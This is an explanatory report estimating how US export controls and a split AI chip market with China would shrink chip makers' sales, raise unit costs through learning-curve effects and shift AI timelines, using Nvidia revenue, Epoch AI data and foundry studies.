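# How Market Size Affects the Pace of AI Chip Progress and AI Timelines

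## AI chips, their markets and why AI forecasts depend on them

An AI chip is a processor suited to modern artificial intelligence, which requires huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Companies link thousands of these chips in data centres to train AI models on large amounts of data and then run them for users. The computing power, or "compute", that a developer can afford strongly influences how capable its models become, so people who forecast AI progress closely follow how fast chips improve, what they cost and who can buy them.

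The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If such restrictions last, they produce a market split, a lasting division of chip buyers and sellers into groups that trade little or nothing with each other. People often say that a split slows American chip makers or delays AI altogether, and either claim might be right. Judging them requires estimating how much chip makers' lost sales would change the date at which AI reaches a given ability.

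### Who makes an AI chip

Most companies whose names appear on AI chips design them and leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei all work this way, sending their designs to a factory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that these five had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and engineers design each chip for one particular manufacturing process.

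That process usually belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or company that manufactures other firms' chip designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Its machines print circuits onto round slices of silicon, called wafers, in hundreds of steps, and a flaw at any step can ruin a chip. The lower the yield, which is the share of chips without defects, the more each good chip costs. TSMC depends on toolmakers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.

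An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins this memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the production cost of one chip includes about $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, $1,000 for packages that fail their tests, and $900 for the processor. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000, but the difference is not all profit, because the $6,400 excludes research and software.

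These suppliers depend on AI to different degrees. Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Smartphone chips and other products make up much of the rest of that processor output. Losing AI chip buyers would therefore hurt the memory and packaging lines far more than TSMC's wafer lines, and an estimate that treats the chip industry as one producer will miss this difference.

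AI chip buyers are mostly large cloud companies, which use the chips themselves or rent them out. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Of that, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest data centre operators, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

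### What a new generation changes

A chip generation is a new chip design or manufacturing process that replaces the previous one. Nvidia aims to release a new design every year. Its Rubin chips began to replace the Blackwell generation in 2026 and brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At the launch, Nvidia (2026) claimed that Rubin needs a quarter as many chips as Blackwell to train one common type of model, and that it cuts the cost of running such models to as little as a tenth. These are a seller's best cases, but they show how large an improvement Nvidia wants buyers to expect each year.

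The gains come from several sources. Foundries fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area, and designers arrange them better for AI work. Designers have also let chips calculate with less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. But common AI number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for more gains of this kind. Future gains will have to come more from transistors and design, which are expensive to improve.

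### Better chips, more chips and more money

Price-performance is the number of computing operations that a buyer obtains per dollar of hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat it as the function that converts dollars into operations; the efficiency of the algorithms then converts operations into model performance. For a whole market, Epoch AI calculates it as

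price-performance = total performance of the chips sold ÷ total dollars paid for them

and two identities follow:

compute bought = money spent × price-performance

compute bought = number of chips × performance per chip

Chip quality, the number of chips and spending on chips can grow at different rates, though people often confuse them. Nvidia's top AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, six times as much, but the 2022 chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A firm that multiplied its chip budget by six between those years would have bought the same number of chips, with about a hundred times the computing power.

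The contributions of spending and price-performance to compute growth vary from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars, add up to about $39 billion of AI chip spending in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. In 2024 spending tripled while price-performance rose 23%, so nearly all the extra compute came from higher spending. In 2025 spending rose 63% and price-performance rose 91%, as buyers moved to Blackwell. Over the three years the trend in price-performance was 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth in a single year can therefore be far above or below the trend.

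Price-performance can also change without any change in the chips. Sellers can raise it by cutting their margins, and the average also depends on the mix of buyers. In one quarter of early 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market with about a third of the performance per dollar of its standard H100. Excluding the H20 raises average price-performance for that quarter by about 9%. Closing the Chinese market would therefore raise the average and look like faster chip progress.

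The price of reaching a given score on an AI test falls much faster than hardware price-performance improves. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten per year for frontier models. That price reflects better algorithms and cheaper models as well as better hardware, so it cannot be used to measure hardware price-performance.

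### Why AI timelines lean on compute

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, often that of transformative AI, which would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasters start from computing power, or compute, because they can count it and because larger training runs have reliably produced better models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The usual method, which the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out from a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, multiplies the compute a dollar buys by the money a developer will spend and the gain from better algorithms. The forecast date is the year when this product, called effective compute, reaches the amount that transformative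 AI would need. Slower chip progress pushes that date back because each dollar buys less compute than it otherwise would.

How far back depends on how much of the growth comes from chips. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three sources:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each training run | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33% |
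| Better chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. Training length will probably be the first factor to stop growing. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers will reach that length around 2027 on current trends.

Most of the growth in the number of chips and hours comes from higher spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold, so the remaining factor of roughly 1.4 comes from cheaper computation. The AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. A market split that slows chip improvement directly affects only the smaller factor, cheaper computation. It can affect spending only if buyers change their budgets in response to worse chips.

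### How the size of a market could matter

Price-performance rises when a better chip sells at the same price or the same chip sells at a lower price, and the number of buyers can affect both.

Chips become cheaper to make as a factory produces more of them, because it wastes fewer wafers and runs its machines better. In the learning curve model, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. With fewer buyers, cumulative output grows more slowly, so unit cost falls more slowly.

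Sales also have to cover fixed costs, such as design or a new factory, which do not depend on how many chips a firm sells. Suppose, for illustration, that a generation of chips costs $5 billion to develop. That comes to $2,500 a chip if the firm sells two million, and nearly $2,800 if it sells 1.8 million. The difference is only about 1% of the price of a $30,000 chip, but it could decide whether a firm goes ahead with a cheaper chip that has a narrow group of buyers.

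A chip firm sets its research budget a year or more before the resulting chips go on sale, so it bases the budget on the sales it expects. If a large group of buyers disappears for good, a better chip earns less and the firm has less reason to pay for developing it.

The effect of a split market is the difference between what Nvidia invests now and what it would invest if it also had Chinese buyers. No accounts record the second, larger figure, so Nvidia's growth doesn't show that the effect is small. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data centre computing chips to China. The chip shortage is a better reason to expect a small effect, at least for now. AI companies want more chips than suppliers can make, so a chip that cannot go to China goes to someone else.

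Closing a market also helps a rival industry grow. Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips have a reason to buy from Huawei, and that revenue pays for Huawei's research. After American controls cut its access to TSMC, Huawei built its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei is still far behind, though. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, an estimate that counts the American loss but not the Chinese gain will overstate the delay.

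### The order of the calculation

The estimate runs through eight steps, and most of them take the result of an earlier one as input.

1. Lost share: the fraction of expected sales that the split takes from chip sellers.
2. Unit cost: how much more each chip costs to make when sellers make fewer.
3. Generations launched: which new chips still earn back their fixed costs.
4. Research spending: how far sellers cut research when they expect to sell less.
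5. Chip performance: how much more slowly chips improve on the smaller budget.
6. Second industry: how much research and computing power the chip makers on the other side of the split add.
7. Compute growth: how much more slowly training compute grows as a result.
8. Date: how much later AI reaches the stated ability.

The most reliable numbers are in the first steps. Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue, and analysts can infer shipments from it. Even so, the size of a restricted market is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to 1.6 million. Estimates of unit cost rely on studies that measured how the cost of making chips falls with output, but applying their learning rates to AI chips is a further assumption. The past growth of compute, which step 7 starts from, is also well measured.

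The middle steps of the chain are less certain. Companies publish their total research spending but rarely what one generation cost, and never what they would have spent in a larger market. Step 5 depends on the returns to research, the exponent that measures how much faster chips improve when research spending rises. It must be estimated from historical data in which budgets, transistor counts and demand all grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. Analysts can count the second industry's current chips, but forecasting its research means guessing about Chinese policy as much as about technology. The date of transformative AI is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how much effective compute it requires.

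## Describing the split and measuring the lost market

The first step is to estimate the share of sales that chip sellers would lose, which depends on what the forecaster means by "decoupling." If Nvidia stops selling its best processors to Chinese firms such as Alibaba, it loses perhaps a tenth of its possible sales. If American firms stop selling China any chips at all, including the charging chips used in phone factories, they lose about a quarter of their revenue.

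### What to settle first

A description of a split should name the seller, the product, the buyer, the government or company that stops the trade, and the expected duration. "American firms sell no AI chips to companies based in China, because one government or the other prevents it, and sellers expect this to last" is precise enough to estimate the lost market, unlike "the US and China decouple."

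Many Chinese companies operate abroad, so defining the buyer takes particular care. A ban on shipments to China still lets Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A ban on serving Chinese companies anywhere closes a larger market because it also ends those rentals.

If the United States blocks a sale that China's government would have blocked anyway, repealing the American rule would not bring the buyer back to Nvidia. A test of the claim that "export controls slow American innovation" should therefore count only the sales that would return if Washington lifted its controls, but a forecast of AI progress should count every lost sale, whoever made the decision.

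How long the split lasts matters because research budgets follow expected sales, and a firm that expects its Chinese customers back next year has little reason to cut research. The rules often have short terms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes most American export rules, suspended one of them for a year, until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then extended the suspension by only two months.

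Sellers' expectations are a better guide than the dates in the rules. In November 2025, Nvidia was already forecasting no revenue from data centre computing chips in China (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), and its forecast a year later again assumed none. Each forecast covers only one quarter, so they don't show what Nvidia expects in 2030, but they do show that it has been planning its near-term business without those sales.

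### Kinds of limit

The United States requires a licence to export processors above a certain performance, which takes Chinese customers away from designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Related rules take customers away from foundries. TSMC and the firms that package chips must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip. A November 2026 rule gave them fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

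Limits on chipmaking tools affect companies that depend on China much more than Nvidia does. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, earned 31% of its revenue there in the last three months of 2024, down from 40% a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). ASML earned about 36% of its revenue there in 2024. World sales of chipmaking equipment reached $117.1 billion that year, partly because of rising Chinese investment, according to SEMI (2025), the industry's trade association. Only part of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue is at risk, because the controls still let them sell China many older machines. But a complete ban on tools would cost these firms a larger share of their sales than a ban on AI chips would cost Nvidia, and everyone who makes advanced chips depends on their research.

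Limits on remote use stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The main example is the rule of 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals roughly 2,500 H100s, each rated at about 4,700. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

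The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to buyers headquartered in the United States, so sellers can also lose customers who are not Chinese. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused related loans.

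China's government can also stop sales, either by withholding import approval or by pressing companies to buy from Chinese makers. Nvidia's accounts look the same whichever government stopped the sale, so revenue figures alone cannot separate the two causes.

Sellers sometimes set conditions stricter than the law requires, and they can drop them faster than a government can repeal a rule. In early November 2026, before the new rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

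Tariffs, by contrast, raise prices without closing a market. The United States charged 25% on Nvidia chips that passed through the country on their way to China, and under an earlier deal it was to receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from such sales. Some buyers pay the higher price, so only part of the trade disappears. A general tariff on chips entering the United States would raise costs for American buyers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes such tariffs, estimates that a 50% rate kept for ten years would cost the American economy $4.4 trillion. A forecaster should treat a tariff as a rise in the price of computing and leave it out of the lost Chinese share.

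### From October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and has widened them several times since. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

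The US government restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, but began to issue licences that summer (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia told investors in August that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, according to Li in TMTPost. It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5% of that. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said on the November call that large orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The shortfall is the best evidence that lifting American controls would not by itself bring Chinese buyers back, though the H20 is a weak chip that they had less reason to want.

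The H200, a stronger chip from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, was a better test. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow its sale to China. The United States eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Sales started slowly. In June, Huawei and other Chinese makers were ahead of Nvidia in their home market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China only around August, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

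In the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had by then restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, saying that national security is causing "major changes in our marketplace".

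The rule on remote use took effect two days after Kress spoke. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS may still change the threshold.

Nanos and colleagues expect further legislation from Congress and name two bills: the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would put limits on remote use into law, and MATCH, which concerns chipmaking tools. On 3 December, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about smuggling and remote access. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the smuggling. An estimate made now should start from the rules in force and give each bill a probability. MATCH would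 affect the size of the market most, because it bears on toolmakers' large sales in China.

### The share for all chips

In 2024, a convenient base year, world sales of all chips came to $630.5 billion, according to the American trade association SIA (2025). American firms accounted for 50.4% of sales, or about $318 billion, according to Converge Digest's report of the SIA figures. China accounted for about 24% of world demand.

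Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for ITIF, used an economic model to estimate what American firms would lose in the first year after a complete break with China. The answer was about $77 billion:

share of revenue lost = $77 billion ÷ $318 billion ≈ 24%

So American firms depend on China about as much as its share of world demand would suggest. Other measures give China a larger share. Voronoi, a data site, puts it at 28.9% of 2024 sales, compared with 30.9% for the Americas. Sales counted by delivery location include chips that Chinese factories put into phones and computers for export. A ban might move some of that assembly elsewhere without ending the chip sales.

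Long also estimated who would gain the business American firms lost. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, firms in the European Union $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. American firms would lose 24% of their revenue, but firms elsewhere outside China would win most of it. Many of those firms buy the same tools and use the same foundries, so toolmakers and foundries would lose far less than 24% of their volume. These are first-year estimates, and Chinese firms would probably win more over a longer period.

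Estimates from before the 2022 controls give a larger loss. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Semiconductors Fact Sheet*, which draws on work from 2020 and 2021, puts the cost of losing all Chinese sales at $83 billion a year. American firms then sold well under $250 billion of chips a year, so the loss would have been more than a third of their revenue. Applying that share to today's industry overstates the loss by about half, because the American industry has since grown, with much of the growth coming from AI chips sold outside China, while the controls have held back sales inside China.

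The 2024 figure for China's share of American firms' sales is probably already too high. ITIF puts world chip revenue at about $791.7 billion in 2025, 14% more than the industry had forecast a year earlier. China's share has fallen if most of the extra growth came from AI data centres outside China.

### The share for AI chips

The lost market is harder to measure for AI chips, because the split has already removed most of the Chinese sales an analyst would want to count. Licensed sales made up 2% of Nvidia's revenue in late 2026, but that share reflects only what two governments allowed. The calculation needs an estimate of what Chinese buyers would have spent without the limits, and the best-known one comes from Huang. In August 2025 he put the opportunity at $50 billion for that year (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*), and he expected it to grow by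 about 50% a year (The National, 2025).

Since those sales are missing from Nvidia's revenue, the share must add them to the total:

lost share = lost sales ÷ (actual sales + lost sales)

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or $463 billion a year. Adding $50 billion of lost sales gives $513 billion, so the lost share is about 10%. But the $50 billion is for 2025 while the revenue is for 2026, and the result depends heavily on how the years are matched. Nvidia reported $57.0 billion for the same quarter of 2025, about half as much. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), an article for investors, gives a newer figure.

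| Lost sales per year | Nvidia's revenue at a yearly rate | Lost share |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (Huang, for 2025) | $228 billion (quarter to October 2025) | 18% |
| $50 billion (Huang, for 2025) | $463 billion (quarter to October 2026) | 10% |
| $70 billion (Castellano) | $463 billion (quarter to October 2026) | 13% |
| $75 billion (Huang's figure plus 50% growth) | $463 billion (quarter to October 2026) | 14% |

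All of these are probably too high for Nvidia itself. Huang was arguing for permission to sell, so he had reason to make the market sound large, and he spoke of capturing "some of" it. Chinese makers would keep part of the business even in an open market. If Nvidia won two-thirds of a $75 billion market, it would gain $50 billion, or 10% again. If it won a third, the share would be about 5%. So 10% is a reasonable central figure, within a range of roughly 5% to 14%.

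China's share also falls when the rest of the world grows faster. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, while Huang had assumed the Chinese market would grow 50%. That difference alone cuts the share from 18% to 14%. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, $50 billion would be a share of about 9%.

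Some people apply the all-chip share to AI chips, which overstates the loss. For Nvidia to be losing 24% of its potential sales, Chinese buyers would have to want $146 billion of its chips a year, nearly twice what Huang's growth rate implies. A maker of phone chips or memory may depend on China far more than Nvidia does, so the 10% share would understate its loss.

As long as the chip shortage lasts and Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it cannot sell in China, even 10% overstates the immediate effect. The 10% is lost demand, which becomes lost revenue only once supply catches up.

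### Sales that still reach Chinese users

Some Nvidia chips serve Chinese users despite the limits, because smugglers bring them into China or Chinese companies rent them abroad. Nvidia was paid for these chips, so they belong in its actual sales. Counting them as lost is a common error that overstates the cost of the split.

The size of this trade is uncertain. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly a million H100s. This is within the range of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power, which only runs through the end of 2025. From public trade statistics alone, Nanos and colleagues put the value of such hardware at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business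 Was Dead*, cites a smaller figure of $3.2 billion, which Reuters found in Chinese procurement records. Huang had said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero.

These numbers change the estimate for 2026. Suppose that Chinese buyers would have spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips in an open market, and that $11 billion of chips reached them anyway along with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales. Nvidia then lost about $37 billion:

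37 ÷ (463 + 37) ≈ 7%

If stricter enforcement and Nvidia's own halt also remove the remaining $13 billion, the loss becomes 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. The November rule could therefore increase the loss by up to three percentage points even if Chinese demand doesn't change. The adjustment is rough because the $11 billion includes the rest of the server as well as Nvidia's chips, and nobody has published a good figure for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

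### The three scenarios

The three scenarios range from the current limits to a much deeper split. All three assume that sellers expect the split to last.

| Scenario | What stops | Share of sales lost | What supports the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present split | American AI chips are shut out of China, and other trade continues | About 10% of potential sales | Nvidia's revenue is measured. Chinese demand is an estimate |
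| Wider split | American firms sell no chips of any kind to China | About 24% of revenue | Total sales for 2024 are measured. The China loss comes from a model |
| Two blocs | Other countries also divide, and know-how stops crossing the line | 40% | Assumed |

The Present split resembles the situation in December 2026, but with the limits enforced more strictly than they have been so far. Its 10% loss is calculated from Nvidia's figures. The loss across all AI chips would be somewhat smaller, because Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own data centres.

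In the Wider split, the 24% loss is an average across American chip firms. Nvidia's loss would be nearer 10%, since it has little else to sell in China. For a study of AI chips alone, 24% is therefore a deliberately pessimistic case.

The 40% loss in Two blocs is not based on data, but it would be severe. 40% of $318 billion is $127 billion, which is $50 billion more than the loss in the Wider split. American firms would have to lose about a fifth of their sales outside China. By Voronoi's figures, Europe made up 8.1% of world chip sales in 2024 and Japan 7.4%, so the extra loss is about as large as losing both. Neither is likely to leave the American side, and the buyers most likely to leave are in the rest of Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. The 40% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The scenario also ends the movement of engineers, tools and published research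 between the two sides, which a percentage of sales does not measure.

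## Estimating how lost volume raises chip costs

Chip makers that sell fewer chips also get less practice at making them. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) uses this as an argument against export controls: if American firms lose sales in China, their costs "won't fall as much as they would otherwise". Economists have found and measured this effect in memory chips and processors. A short formula can estimate how much the lost shares of 10%, 24% and 40% would raise costs. It is harder to tell how much of the past fall in chip costs came from volume and how much from time and research.

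### How a chip factory learns

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a memory chip's early output can be flawed, and that this share can fall below 10% as the producer gains experience. The producer pays to process every wafer whether or not the chips on it work. If the cost per wafer stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to one ninth.

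Volume helps reduce defects because each production run gives engineers more information about faults. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that a TSMC slide about N2, its newest process, named production volume and product variety as the main reasons that defects become rarer. Making many different designs on the same process exposes faults sooner. A foundry that loses a Chinese customer therefore loses design variety as well as wafer volume.

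*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip factories to deliberate efforts to raise yields rather than to volume itself. A foundry with fewer orders could therefore make up some of the lost learning by assigning more engineers to yield problems, though it would have to pay for their time.

### The formula

The learning curve relates the cost of making one more chip to the number made so far:

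cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is an exponent that sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 22% corresponds to b ≈ 0.36, and one of 20% to b ≈ 0.32. The formula covers only production costs, not fixed costs such as design.

Older writing on chips often gives the learning rate as 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that number to a 1979 report by the US Commerce Department, which compared average chip prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 without controlling for anything else. Later studies used better data and found lower rates.

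### Evidence from memory chips

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, which covered seven generations of chip. Firms do not publish what each chip costs to make, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it from prices and market shares. A firm with a larger share can charge more above its cost, and how much more depends on how strongly buyers react to price. The two assumed that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1.8%. They also allowed for firms selling early chips at a loss because making them lowers the cost of later ones.

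Cost fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience, and by 10% to 27% in individual generations. Assuming that buyers react more or less strongly to price hardly changed the average. One producer's experience also lowered other producers' costs, an effect called a learning spillover. A chip made by another firm added about 30% as much to a producer's useful experience as a chip it made itself, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign firms. Because the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, most of a firm's useful experience came from its rivals.

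DRAM is a good guide to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips and is the largest item in the production cost of Nvidia's B200. DRAM is a less certain guide to processors.

### Evidence from foundries

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024, revised February 2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues studied the chips that foundries make for firms such as Nvidia. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers, which recorded the price, quantity and technical features of wafers ordered between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of all wafers ordered by designers without factories. It gives the foundry's country but not its name, so they treated each country as one producer, which is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates.

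Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience:

| What counts as experience | Exponent b | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 0.07 | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 0.19 | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 0.36 | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

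The price history of particular technologies explains the jump. Foundries in Taiwan and Japan introduced the 90-nanometre process first, at high prices that fell quickly. Chinese foundries came later, charged much less from the start, and then cut their prices slowly. If a foundry could learn only from its own output, the slow Chinese decline would mean that foundries learn very little from volume. If Chinese foundries had already learned from those in Taiwan and Japan, their low starting price reflected that learning. Subsidies for early production could also explain the low starting price, and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out. But other countries that entered late also started with low prices, which makes a purely Chinese explanation less likely.

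The 22% rate therefore applies to a broad measure of experience. One of the lower rates is more appropriate for someone who doubts that know-how crosses borders, and it implies a smaller cost increase from a split. At 4.5%, losing 10% of output raises unit cost by 0.7%, and losing 40% raises it by 3.4%.

The data stop in 2019, before the processes that make today's AI chips. TSMC's own figures suggest that learning has continued. Its N2 process had fewer defects than its predecessor, N3, at the same stage of development. SemiWiki, citing a company presentation, reports that yields improved faster on N2 than on earlier processes, even though N2 is more complex.

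### When know-how crosses the line

Both studies treat experience as a weighted sum:

experience = own output + σ × others' output

The weight σ is about 0.3 in Irwin and Klenow's data. In Goldberg and colleagues' data it is 0.14, so a foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from one made abroad.

Suppose that American-side producers would make 100 units in an open market, and that a split moves 10 of them to Chinese producers. If no know-how passes between the two sides, American-side experience falls to 90. If σ is 0.14, the 10 units made in China still add 1.4, and experience falls to 91.4. With b = 0.36, unit cost rises by 3.9% in the first case and 3.3% in the second.

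The difference is larger when more output moves. In Two blocs, 40 units move, and costs rise 20% if know-how stops at the border and 16% if it still crosses with a weight of 0.14. With Irwin and Klenow's weight of 0.3, the increase would be 13%. So ending the flow of know-how accounts for 4 to 8 percentage points of the 20%.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest several ways that know-how spreads. A toolmaker such as ASML improves a machine while working with one foundry and then sells it to others. Chip designers take lessons from one foundry to the next, and firms license technology or hire each other's engineers. All of these depend on people choosing to share or governments allowing them to.

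Stopping the flow of know-how between TSMC and Chinese foundries would hurt the Chinese foundries much more. TSMC would lose little because it is usually the first to produce a technology and has nobody to learn it from. Chinese foundries, as latecomers, start with no output of their own and rely on what others have learned.

### One rise in cost and a fixed delay

Suppose that chip output grows at a steady rate g, and that a split permanently removes a share s of it. Cumulative output then settles at (1−s) times what it would have been. Putting both totals into the learning curve and dividing one cost by the other gives

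cost with the split ÷ cost without it = (1−s)^(−b)

This ratio does not depend on time, so once the gap has opened, it stays proportionally the same and cost keeps falling at the same yearly rate as before, b × g. If the learning rate is 22% and output doubles every year, cost falls by 22% a year with or without the split. People who say that a 10% smaller market makes chips improve 10% more slowly every year are confusing a one-time cost increase with a permanent slowdown.

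The step can also be expressed as a delay. The smaller industry reaches any given cumulative total later, because it first has to make up the missing share. At growth rate g this takes

delay = −ln(1−s) ÷ g

where g is a continuous rate: 0.69 if output doubles every year, and 0.095 if it grows by 10% a year. The exponent b has dropped out. A steeper learning curve makes the split more expensive but doesn't make the delay any longer.

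With b = 0.36, the three scenarios give these results:

| Scenario | Output lost | Rise in unit cost | Delay if output doubles yearly | Delay if output grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present split | 10% | 4% | 2 months | 1 year |
| Wider split | 24% | 10% | 5 months | 3 years |
| Two blocs | 40% | 20% | 9 months | 5 years |

With Nvidia's revenue doubling in a year, the faster growth rate is much more accurate for AI chips. A rate of 10% suits a mature product, such as a charging chip, but using it for AI chips raises the estimated delay from months to years.

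The cost increase also takes time to appear, because the chips that producers have already made still count toward cumulative output. The gap in cumulative output reaches half its final size in the time it takes that output to double. If it doubles every year, the Present split raises unit cost by about 2% after one year and 3.4% after three. If it grows 10% a year, the gap takes seven years to reach half its final size.

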